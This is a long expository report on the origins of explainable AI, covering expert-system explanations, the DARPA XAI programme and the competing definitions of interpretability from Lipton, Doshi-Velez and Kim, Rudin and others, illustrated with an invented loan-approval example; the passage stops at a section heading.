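# The founding position papers of explainable AI and the dispute over what counts as an explanation

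## Where explainable AI came from and what its basic terms mean

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Work on the problem goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s. The field took its present shape between 2016 and 2019, when the US Department of Defense began to fund it and a handful of position papers gave conflicting accounts of what should count as an explanation of a machine's decision. Much of the dispute is over whether it is enough to explain a complicated system from the outside, or whether the system itself has to be simple enough to follow.

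### Models and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns a description of a case into an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation. The items in the description are called features, such as income and missed payments in a loan application, or the pixels in a photograph. A programmer chooses the function's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit past examples.

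The example from here on is a lender invented for this report. The lender's model takes two features, income in tens of thousands and the number of missed payments. It approves a loan if income is at least 4 and missed payments are at most 1, or if income is at least 8, regardless of missed payments. The lender keeps this rule secret. It refuses an applicant who has an income of 3 and two missed payments.

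Whether anyone can follow a model depends heavily on its form. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the lender would approve whenever the total passed a cutoff. Such a model is easy to read because each weight gives the effect of one more unit of its feature, but no pair of weights reproduces the hidden rule. The rule approves income 4 with one missed payment and refuses income 3 with none, so a missed payment would have to weigh less than 10,000 of income. The rule also refuses income 7 with two missed payments, so a missed payment would also have to weigh more than 30,000. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, can reproduce the rule by testing whether income is at least 8, whether it is at least 4, and whether missed payments are at most 1.

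A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the result on. With enough units, a network can fit very intricate patterns, which is why networks dominate work with images and language. Large networks have billions of weights. Anyone with the model file can inspect every weight, but will rarely find a step among them that a person would recognise as a reason.

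People therefore call the network a black box, meaning a model whose workings a person cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. The lender's rule is a black box only because it is secret, and anyone allowed to read it would understand it in a minute. But publishing a network's billion weights would not help most readers understand how it works.

### Kinds of explanation

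One way to avoid a black box is to use an *inherently interpretable model*, whose designers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. A short decision tree is the usual example. The alternative is a *post hoc explanation*, which accounts for a trained model's output using a method separate from the model's own computation.

Suppose an auditor can submit applications to the lender but cannot see its rule. She might fit a simpler model, called a *surrogate model*, to the lender's decisions. Hers approves anyone with an income of at least 4 and at most one missed payment. It differs from the lender's rule only for people who earn 8 or more and have missed at least two payments. If those people are 2% of applicants, the surrogate's *fidelity*, or rate of agreement with the lender, is 98%. It still omits an entire route to approval, so high fidelity does not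 guarantee *faithfulness*, which is how far an explanation reflects the computation the model carries out. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful, and a bank clerk would probably find the auditor's version convincing.

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. The scores depend on a comparison that often goes unstated. If we compare the refused applicant with someone who has an income of 5 and no missed payments, either difference alone is enough to turn an approval into a refusal, so income and missed payments both contribute. If we instead compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 9 and no missed payments, only the income matters. For images, researchers usually draw the attribution as highlighted pixels, called a *saliency map*.

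A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The refused applicant has two obvious ones. An income of 8 would have led to approval with the same payment record, and so would an income of 4 with one fewer missed payment. In the second case, neither change alone would have been enough.

Each of these accounts can be *local*, explaining one output, or *global*, explaining the model's behaviour as a whole. The auditor's surrogate is global because it covers every possible applicant. The counterfactuals are local, so they might be useless to another applicant.

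### Explanation in expert systems

The first programs to explain themselves were expert systems, which held the knowledge of human specialists as explicit rules. MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, worked backwards from a goal, such as naming the organism, to the facts it needed, and recorded every goal and rule along the way. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how a physician could consult that record. When the program requested a fact, the physician could type WHY, and it printed the current goal and the rule that required the fact, separating the conditions already established from those still open. The physician could type HOW to see the rules behind an earlier conclusion.

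In a sample session, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays a rule under which an infection from outside the hospital, together with three laboratory findings already on record, would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW about one of those findings displays only a reminder that the physician supplied it in answer to question 11.

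These answers were faithful because they came from the rules that had produced the advice, but they were less useful than the designers had hoped. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. MYCIN could cite this rule but not justify it, because the reasons (the drug deposits in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth) were not in its rule base. Some of what the program did had no medical reason. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, and this often determined which question it asked first.

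The lender's rule has the same difficulty on a small scale. A tree that tests income first refuses the applicant after two income tests, so missed payments don't appear in its trace. A tree that tests missed payments first gives the same answer for every possible applicant, but its trace for this refusal is "more than one missed payment, and income below 8". Each trace is faithful to its own tree, but the two would give the applicant different ideas of why they were refused.

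Clancey also found no natural stopping point for an explanation. One can expand the tetracycline rule step by step down to the chemistry of bonding, and which steps are worth giving depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. He noticed too that a false explanation can be useful. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, though biological research had discredited that account. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) took a more modest view of the justifications he had wanted to add. He now regarded them as "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader see why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but don't prove the rule correct.

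In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout had reached a similar conclusion while working on an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program's own trace contained no such reason. It listed operations such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and several of these were record-keeping steps more likely to confuse a physician than to help.

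Swartout pointed out that a program can run without the reasons its programmer needed to write it, much as a person can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. To preserve those reasons, his system, XPLAIN, generated the advice program automatically from an abstract goal, a store of medical facts and some general principles, one of which was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. It recorded how each step followed from these and drew its justifications from that record. This worked because someone had first written down the medical knowledge, whereas a neural network trained on examples comes with no such store of reasons.

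The name "explainable AI" came later. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described "Explainable AI (XAI)" in a computer game that the US Army used to train infantry captains. They often get credit for the term, though they did not claim to have coined it and cited an earlier "Explainable Expert System" by Swartout and two co-authors. After a simulated mission, the trainee could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon, such as its current task or how much ammunition it had left. But the trainee could not learn why a platoon should secure the perimeter before assaulting a building, because the game stored the procedure without its purpose, the same problem as in the tetracycline example some twenty years earlier.

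Early versions of the game also explained the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep trainees' attention on platoons and partly because the explanations accurately showed faulty behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

### The DARPA programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, popularized the name "explainable AI". In its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Early rule-based systems could produce a trace of their reasoning for people to read, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The machine-learning methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain.

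DARPA's explainable AI programme began in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can give its user the reasons for its decisions, show its strengths and weaknesses, and let the user anticipate its future behaviour. Only the first requirement concerns particular decisions, so a list of the reasons for one decision would not satisfy the other two, which are global, meaning that they concern the system's behaviour as a whole.

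According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. This choice shifts the emphasis from the form of the model to the interaction between the system and its user. DARPA's intended users were an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator deciding when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. In the loan case, the corresponding user is the loan officer. The design largely leaves out people like the applicant, who never operate the system but have to live with its output.

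The agency proposed three technical strategies:

- *Deep explanation* meant changing neural networks so that they learn features people can put a name to, or training a second network to write explanations of the first. In slides from the programme's first year, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives a specimen, a sentence that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its head.
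- *Interpretable models* meant learning more structured or causal models in place of opaque ones. One of the examples in the call was the Bayesian rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules learned from data, whose inventors included Cynthia Rudin, later the sharpest critic of explaining black boxes at all.
- *Model induction* meant experimenting with any model from the outside and inferring an approximate, explainable one from its responses. The example was LIME, a method then only months old.

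Under model induction, the call also invited techniques that would use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The call left open whether these explanations also had to be faithful to that reasoning. The woodpecker sentence raises the same doubt about faithfulness, since a second network could learn to write good sentences about woodpeckers without tracking what the first network had responded to. DARPA funded both inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations, which it saw as different points on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and it did not ask its teams to settle which was better.

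Eleven teams, most of them led by universities, built the systems. The programme's two problem areas were classifying events in multimedia data and controlling simulated autonomous systems. Five teams worked only on the first, three only on the second, and three on both. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) had expected each team to cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year, although the actual awards may have differed.

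A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was assigned to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation and turn it into a model that the other teams could use. It did not have to build a learning system. Clancey, who had puzzled over the tetracycline rule, records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he contributed to this work.

Gunning and Aha accepted that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, and rejected the idea. The test of an explanation was whether it helped a person, so the programme needed experiments with people. Four kinds of measurement were central to the plan:

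| What the programme planned to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users rate how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Users try to predict what the system will do in new situations |
| Task performance | Users do the job that the system is there to support |
| Appropriate trust | Users judge when to rely on the system and when not to |

The plan for the first round was to compare users who had full explanations with users who had partial explanations, users who had none, and users of a standard system that could not produce explanations. The last two comparisons separate the benefit of an explanation from the effect of having a better or worse model.

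Faithfulness was not a separate category. The mental-model test comes closest, since a user with a false picture of the system ought to predict its decisions badly. But the auditor's surrogate would pass that test on 98 applicants in 100, and a satisfaction rating would not catch the omission.

### What would explain the refusal

The position papers suggest different answers when the applicant with an income of 3 and 2 missed payments asks why the lender refused. Zachary Lipton would first ask what the applicant needs the answer for, because "interpretable" has several meanings. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim would test candidate explanations on people with a task to do. Tim Miller would take the question to mean why the lender refused *rather than* approved, and would answer with the one or two causes that explain the difference. Rudin would have the lender use a rule that anyone can read,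 as it does here, and show it to the applicant. Defenders of post hoc methods would reply that many models cannot be written out in a sentence, and that an applicant who learns what to change gets most of what an explanation is meant to provide.

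## Lipton's case that interpretability is several different things

In the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In the workshop paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the word had no settled meaning and the claims made with it only looked scientific. After surveying the literature, he concluded that researchers were using one word for several distinct ideas. He especially questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks (networks with many layers) are not.

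### Why people ask for interpretability

Researchers usually grade a model on a test set of cases they kept out of training, using a score such as the percentage of correct predictions. Lipton reasons that someone who sees a good score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. Often nobody knows how to express it as a formula. A company might want its hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as to pick productive employees, but it can't easily score a model on its ethics.

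Lipton found five such aims in the literature:

- *Trust.* If trust just means confidence that the model performs well, a good test score is enough. But people may also want to know which cases the model gets wrong, since handing over control costs little if the model only errs where people would err too.
- *Causality.* Models learn associations, and researchers hope to read hypotheses about causes from them, which they can then test by experiment.
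- *Transferability.* The model should keep working when conditions differ from those in the training data, including when its own use changes the conditions.
- *Informativeness.* A person making a decision may want more than a verdict. Lipton's example is a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The bare name of a conference gives her little to combine with what she already knows.
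- *Fair and ethical decisions.* Courts use predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to detain, and an accuracy score gives little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race.

These aims require different kinds of information. A doctor might learn a lot from similar past cases, even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. A court checking for discrimination would probably need to know whether the model relies on race or on something closely linked to it.

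### The pneumonia model

Lipton illustrates transferability with a model that rated pneumonia patients as safer if they also had asthma. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, as about 10% did, so that a hospital could admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017), who worked on the study, recalled in a talk that neural networks were the most accurate method. The team nevertheless chose logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, because a program that learned if-then rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

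The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors, who considered them very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. This brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model that rated them low-risk would therefore be right as long as doctors kept treating them as high-risk. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have sent these patients home and withheld the treatment that had made the model's predictions accurate. A test set would not have revealed the problem, because the patients in it had received the same special care as those in the training data.

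The team found the asthma rule in a rule learner trained on the same kind of data as the neural network. They did not look inside the network itself, but inferred that it had probably learned the rule too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Caruana reports that a later model showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule learner had missed. He believes the old network had learned those as well.

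*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes the later study, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The study used a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features. A doctor can look at the curve for one feature without having to understand the rest.

The curve shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk but not why, and recognising the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. In the pneumonia case, the important part of the explanation was in the training data. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, complained that the explanation methods of the time mostly described how a model uses its features and neglected how the training data produced the model.

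### Transparency

Lipton sorts the proposed approaches to interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretation, which concerns what we can learn from the model besides its prediction. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training procedure, and a model may be transparent at one level but not another.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decision trees are a common example, though whether a tree is simulatable depends on its size. A tree that asks 20 yes-no questions in a row can have 2²⁰ endpoints, over a million, far more than anyone can keep in mind. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, and a person can compute its output by hand in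 a few minutes. Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than compact networks.

Lipton notes that a single prediction from the huge tree still takes only 20 tests, so a person can follow one decision without understanding the whole model. Simulatability may therefore need two versions, one based on the size of the model and another on the computation needed for a single prediction. Lipton also accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacities limit what it can mean, and a network with billions of parameters is too large for a person to simulate on any reading.

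A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The 13-parameter network might well fail this test, because its hidden units may not represent anything a person would recognise. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs also fails, even if its arithmetic is simple.

Lipton warns against blindly accepting the weights of a linear model, even though they look like the ideal case of interpretability. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 younger patients, of whom 100 are vaccinated, and 1,000 older patients, of whom 900 are vaccinated. The vaccine lowers the risk of flu from 4% to 2% in younger patients and from 12% to 10% in older ones. We expect 92 cases among the 1,000 vaccinated patients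 (2 younger and 90 older) and 48 among the 1,000 unvaccinated (36 younger and 12 older). A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +4.4 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. When we add age as a feature, the weight becomes −2 points.

Both weights describe their own models accurately, but only one is a good guide to the vaccine, and a reader can't tell which from the weights alone.

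A similar problem came up in the lawsuit over race in Harvard's undergraduate admissions. Murdoch and colleagues recount that the university's own research office fitted a logistic regression in which being Asian and not low-income had a weight of −0.418, a statistically significant association with a lower chance of admission. Harvard's expert controlled for certain other variables and found that the effect of race was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed, because such weights can at best show association, not causation.

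*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not seen. This is reassuring when a system has to retrain itself automatically. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks, whose training worked very well, though researchers did not understand why.

### Post hoc interpretation

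Lipton describes four common forms of post hoc interpretation:

- *Text.* In one system he discusses, one model chooses actions and another writes explanations of the strategy. The second model learns to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so it may produce a plausible account that doesn't match how the first model chose.
- *Visualization.* Researchers can alter an image so that it excites particular units in a network more strongly. When one group tried this, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.
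- *Local explanation.* A saliency map can highlight the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- *Example.* The system reports the past cases that are most similar according to the model's internal representation, much as a doctor might cite a case study.

All four leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy, but it is hard to know whether the explanations are correct. The 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that work on text explanations has "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people which explanations they prefer. It also questions LIME, which explains a black box's output for one input by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour near that input. Unlike most saliency maps, LIME works on models that have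 no gradient (a measure of how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input). But people mostly use it on models that do have one, and Lipton can't see what it then provides beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient.

Human decision-makers are hard to fit under a single definition of interpretability. Some authors call them interpretable because they can explain their actions. But humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and the way a judge reaches a decision may be quite different from the way she explains it. If her post hoc explanation is enough to make her interpretable, a black box with a good post hoc explanation could qualify too, whereas a definition that requires transparency would exclude them both.

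Lipton is still wary of post hoc explanations. He cites reports that universities attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, when these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns against building machines that give similarly misleading explanations at scale.

### What Lipton concludes

Lipton denies that linear models are in every sense more interpretable than deep networks. They are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to approach a network's accuracy, which makes it less decomposable, and with enough features it also stops being simulatable. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to people, and they learn internal representations that researchers can visualize or put into words.

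A linear model with five familiar features is easier to follow than a large network at all three levels of transparency, and Lipton does not argue otherwise. His comparison is persuasive only when the simple model needs complicated features to perform as well as the network, and Rudin would dispute how often that happens.

Lipton's main recommendation is that anyone who claims interpretability should say which kind they mean. Researchers can demonstrate transparency directly. If they offer a post hoc interpretation, they should state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

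Lipton warns that insisting on transparency can conflict with other goals. For example, models that doctors can follow might win their trust in the short term but hold back improvements in health care in the longer term. He also warns that post hoc interpretations can mislead, especially if developers tune them to what people want to hear, because the result may be plausible but wrong even if nobody intended it. Lipton objects to giving up accuracy for transparency without a good reason. The pneumonia team gave up some accuracy for a model they could understand, but they had a specific danger in mind.

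### Rival definitions

Other researchers did propose definitions, but these describe different properties. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict" its results. This is easy to test. They showed people examples from two groups of images and asked which group a new image belonged to, although their pilot study had only three participants.

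Biran and Cotton (2017) call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either by inspecting it or through an explanation it produces. Beisbart and Räz (2022) quote this definition in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's approach and describes interpretability as how well a human could understand the decisions in the given context. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand.

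*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes interpretability from completeness, which the other definitions tend to combine. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals in a way people can understand. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately and lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation would be perfectly complete but hard to understand, since one popular image classifier has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations per image.

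Since the two goals conflict, Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by how well it does across the range from the simplest description to the most complete. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase the trust of people who can't understand its limitations. Their notion of completeness still differs from faithfulness, because a surrogate like the auditor's can predict a model's behavior well without being faithful.

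Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as using a model to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data, which shifts attention from the model to the world. Because errors can arise both in fitting the model and in interpreting it, they require *predictive accuracy* (the model fits the data) and *descriptive accuracy* (the interpretation captures what the model learned). They also require *relevancy* (the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem).

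Rudin (2019) treats interpretability as a constraint on the model itself. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses her idea as the optimisation problem of choosing the parameters θ that minimise the prediction error L(f(z; θ), y), subject to the condition that f is "interpretable" for h. Here f is the model, z its input, y the correct answer and h the person who has to understand the model. The formula does not define "interpretable", so that definition still has to be supplied.

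Read literally, the definitions disagree about particular systems:

| Definition | What it requires | A system it would count, and a definition that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Users can predict the results correctly and quickly | A neural network whose loan decisions officers have learned to predict from examples. Rudin would exclude it because nobody constrained its form. |
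| Biran and Cotton | A human can understand the operations | A chess program with a clear account of how it searches for moves. Kim and colleagues would exclude it because users still can't predict the moves. |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | A human can understand the terms of the explanation | A bird classifier with a readable sentence for each answer. Biran and Cotton would exclude it if the sentences don't help anyone understand how it operates. |
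| Gilpin and colleagues | A human can understand a description of the internals | A network in which researchers have found the units that respond to dog faces. Murdoch and colleagues would exclude it if this gives no insight into the problem at hand. |
| Murdoch and colleagues | The model yields relevant knowledge about the data | A network that predicts a brain cell's responses and lets neuroscientists find the images that excite the cell. Gilpin and colleagues would exclude it if its internals stay obscure. |
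| Rudin | The model's form is simple enough for its audience to follow | The pneumonia model with 46 features, which doctors can read one curve at a time. Kim and colleagues would exclude it if doctors can't quickly predict the total. |

### Whether a plural concept is a defect

One might reply that a word can have several meanings without causing harm. Doctors use "health" for the state of the heart, the lungs and the mind without difficulty. Beisbart and Räz make this point more carefully. They suggest that interpretability is about understanding a subject as a whole, which philosophers call objectual understanding. That involves answering several types of question, so we should expect different explanations for different questions. They think philosophers should work out these explanations even if no unified picture results.

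This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the concept is incoherent, but it doesn't answer Lipton's complaint that people establish one property and claim the benefits of another, which is easy to do when both are called interpretability. A healthy heart isn't evidence of healthy lungs. Similarly, showing that a model is simulatable doesn't show that it is fair, and showing that users like its explanations doesn't show that they understand the model.

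Beisbart and Räz also suggest that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money, and so resist Krishnan's proposal to pursue the underlying goals without it. The comparison seems weak. Money is useful because any dollar can replace any other, but the kinds of interpretability are not interchangeable. For example, an appealing text explanation cannot replace decomposability if the task is to find a dangerous rule about asthma.

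### Whether usage has converged

By 2025, people in the field had partly converged on a common usage. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports on 15 interviews in industry and academia. In 10 of them, participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output, and treated explainability as the broader term. This sense of "interpretability" is close to Lipton's transparency. But the paper's literature review found that some papers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and that those that distinguish them disagree on how.

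Researchers also disagree about whether interpretability depends on the field. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as mainly a feature of the model's form, independent of the data and of knowledge about the domain. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) instead proposes that experts in each industry draw up a list of constraints, and that a model count as interpretable only if it satisfies all of them. The same model could then be interpretable to an insurer but not to a hospital. Both papers apply the word to the model itself, so under either definition a good explanation would not make a black box interpretable.

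The meaning of "explanation" is also unsettled. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examined four methods that produce saliency maps by working backwards through a network, and found that each rests on different assumptions. The simplest method treats the gradient itself as the explanation. Another, integrated gradients, explains an input only relative to a reference input, much as the loan applicant's attribution depended on the comparison. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that testing a method by the standards of another tradition may be difficult or meaningless. Their philosophical labels are debatable, but if two methods measure different things, a disagreement between their maps doesn't show that either is wrong.

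A few recent papers try to define interpretability mathematically, partly in response to Murphy's 2023 claim that no universal mathematical definition of it exists or ever will. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a condition called inference equivariance. In mathematics, equivariance means that translating before computing gives the same result as translating afterward. Applied to interpretability, it means roughly that a person reasoning in their own terms should reach the same answer as the model. The condition is similar to the prediction test of Kim and colleagues. According to the paper, checking it directly is intractable without further assumptions.

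*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) responds to Murphy with a definition based on symmetries, which are changes that leave some property of a system the same. It acknowledges that many interpretability researchers may find the mathematics unfamiliar. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question and offers its own theory.

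## Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for testing explanations on people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted researchers to give evidence that their systems were interpretable, whereas Lipton wanted them to say which kind of interpretability they meant. Researchers at the time usually argued that a system was interpretable in one of two ways. Some showed that it was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability.

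Doshi-Velez and Kim didn't consider it unreasonable to judge interpretability by intuition, since people are the right judges of what people can understand. But we can't tell by intuition whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or whether a model that uses five features is more interpretable than one that compares each case to five typical examples.

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, but they left "explain" undefined. They proposed using experiments to find out which explanations help people with which tasks, then deriving a working definition from the results.

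### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to *incompleteness*, a gap between what people want from a system and what they have written down as a formal problem. An explanation can help people notice what the formal problem left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. When a system combines several sensor readings to estimate a missile's location, the estimate may be wrong, but engineers who know how the sensors err can calculate the likely size of the error and plan for it. A lender with records of only 200 past borrowers can also calculate how uncertain its predictions are. But if the lender has never considered whether its model treats recent immigrants fairly, that calculation won't reveal any unfairness. In statistical terms, they associate uncertainty with quantified variance and incompleteness with unquantified bias.

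They give five scenarios in which a problem is incomplete:

- *Scientific understanding.* Nobody can fully specify what counts as knowledge, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
- *Safety.* Engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so they can't test them all.
- *Ethics.* A lender may want fair decisions but have an idea of fairness too abstract to encode. Even if it protects particular groups, it may overlook a bias that nobody anticipated.
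- *Mismatched objectives.* The system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might choose the best treatment for controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it.
- *Trade-offs.* Privacy and accuracy may both have exact definitions, but people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other.

The pneumonia model is an example of mismatched objectives. The hospital wanted to know which patients would be safe at home, but the data showed which patients survived with the care they received.

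Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs an explanation. They exempt systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences, and systems that address thoroughly studied problems and have proved themselves in real use. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only for the second reason. The requirement of real use is important because the pneumonia model would have passed a test on patients kept out of training.

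The ad server is a less convincing example. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) themselves name targeted news and advertising as areas where the public has not yet agreed on what to allow, which sounds a lot like incompleteness. They also point out that if people can quantify a goal, they can often hold a system to it without understanding the system. A regulator could monitor a lender's decisions by race and catch small disparities that someone reading individual explanations would miss. A designer could guarantee that a higher income never hurts an applicant, which is true of the hidden loan rule. But monitoring covers only what someone thought to record, so explanations may still help find problems nobody was looking for.

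### Three levels of evaluation

Machine-learning researchers already match their evidence to their claims. They show that a game-playing program can beat strong players, and they test a general method on many standard problems. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to do something similar for explanations, and distinguished three levels of evaluation.

In *application-grounded evaluation*, real users do the real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenter gives it to doctors who are making diagnoses and measures how well they do. Shortening the task makes it easier to recruit doctors. In the loan case, loan officers could review a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and the experimenter could count how many of the wrong ones they overturn with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanations with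 ones written by people.

*Human-grounded evaluation* uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so experiments are cheaper and can be larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks:

- In *forced choice*, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In *forward simulation*, people get an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
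- In *counterfactual simulation*, people get an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

To try forward simulation on the lender, suppose one group reads the auditor's surrogate, which approves anyone with an income of at least 4 and at most one missed payment. A second group reads the lender's full rule, which also approves anyone with an income of at least 8. Both groups then predict the lender's decisions on four applicants:

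| Applicant | Lender's decision | Prediction from the surrogate | Prediction from the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, no missed payments | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Income 3, two missed payments | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 6, three missed payments | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 9, three missed payments | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

A careful reader gets three out of four answers right from the surrogate and all four from the full rule. An answer is correct if it matches the lender's decision, because the test measures how well the reader understands the model. "Refuse" is therefore correct for the second applicant even if that applicant would have repaid the loan.

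The result depends heavily on which applicants the experimenter chooses. Only 2% of real applicants fall into the gap between the two rules. If she picks 50 at random, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them fall into it, in which case the two explanations will look equally good. She would learn more by deliberately including applicants on whom the explanations disagree.

The other two tasks could also miss the difference. In a forced choice, many people might prefer the surrogate because it is shorter and sounds like a sensible lending policy. In counterfactual simulation, a reader of the surrogate would say that the lender would have approved the applicant with an income of 6 and three missed payments if that applicant had missed at most one. This is correct, so an experimenter who accepts any correct answer would give it full marks. But the applicant can't undo a missed payment,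 and only the full rule shows that earning more would also work.

In *functionally-grounded evaluation*, researchers test an explanation without people by scoring it on a formal property that stands in for its quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

### When a proxy is sound

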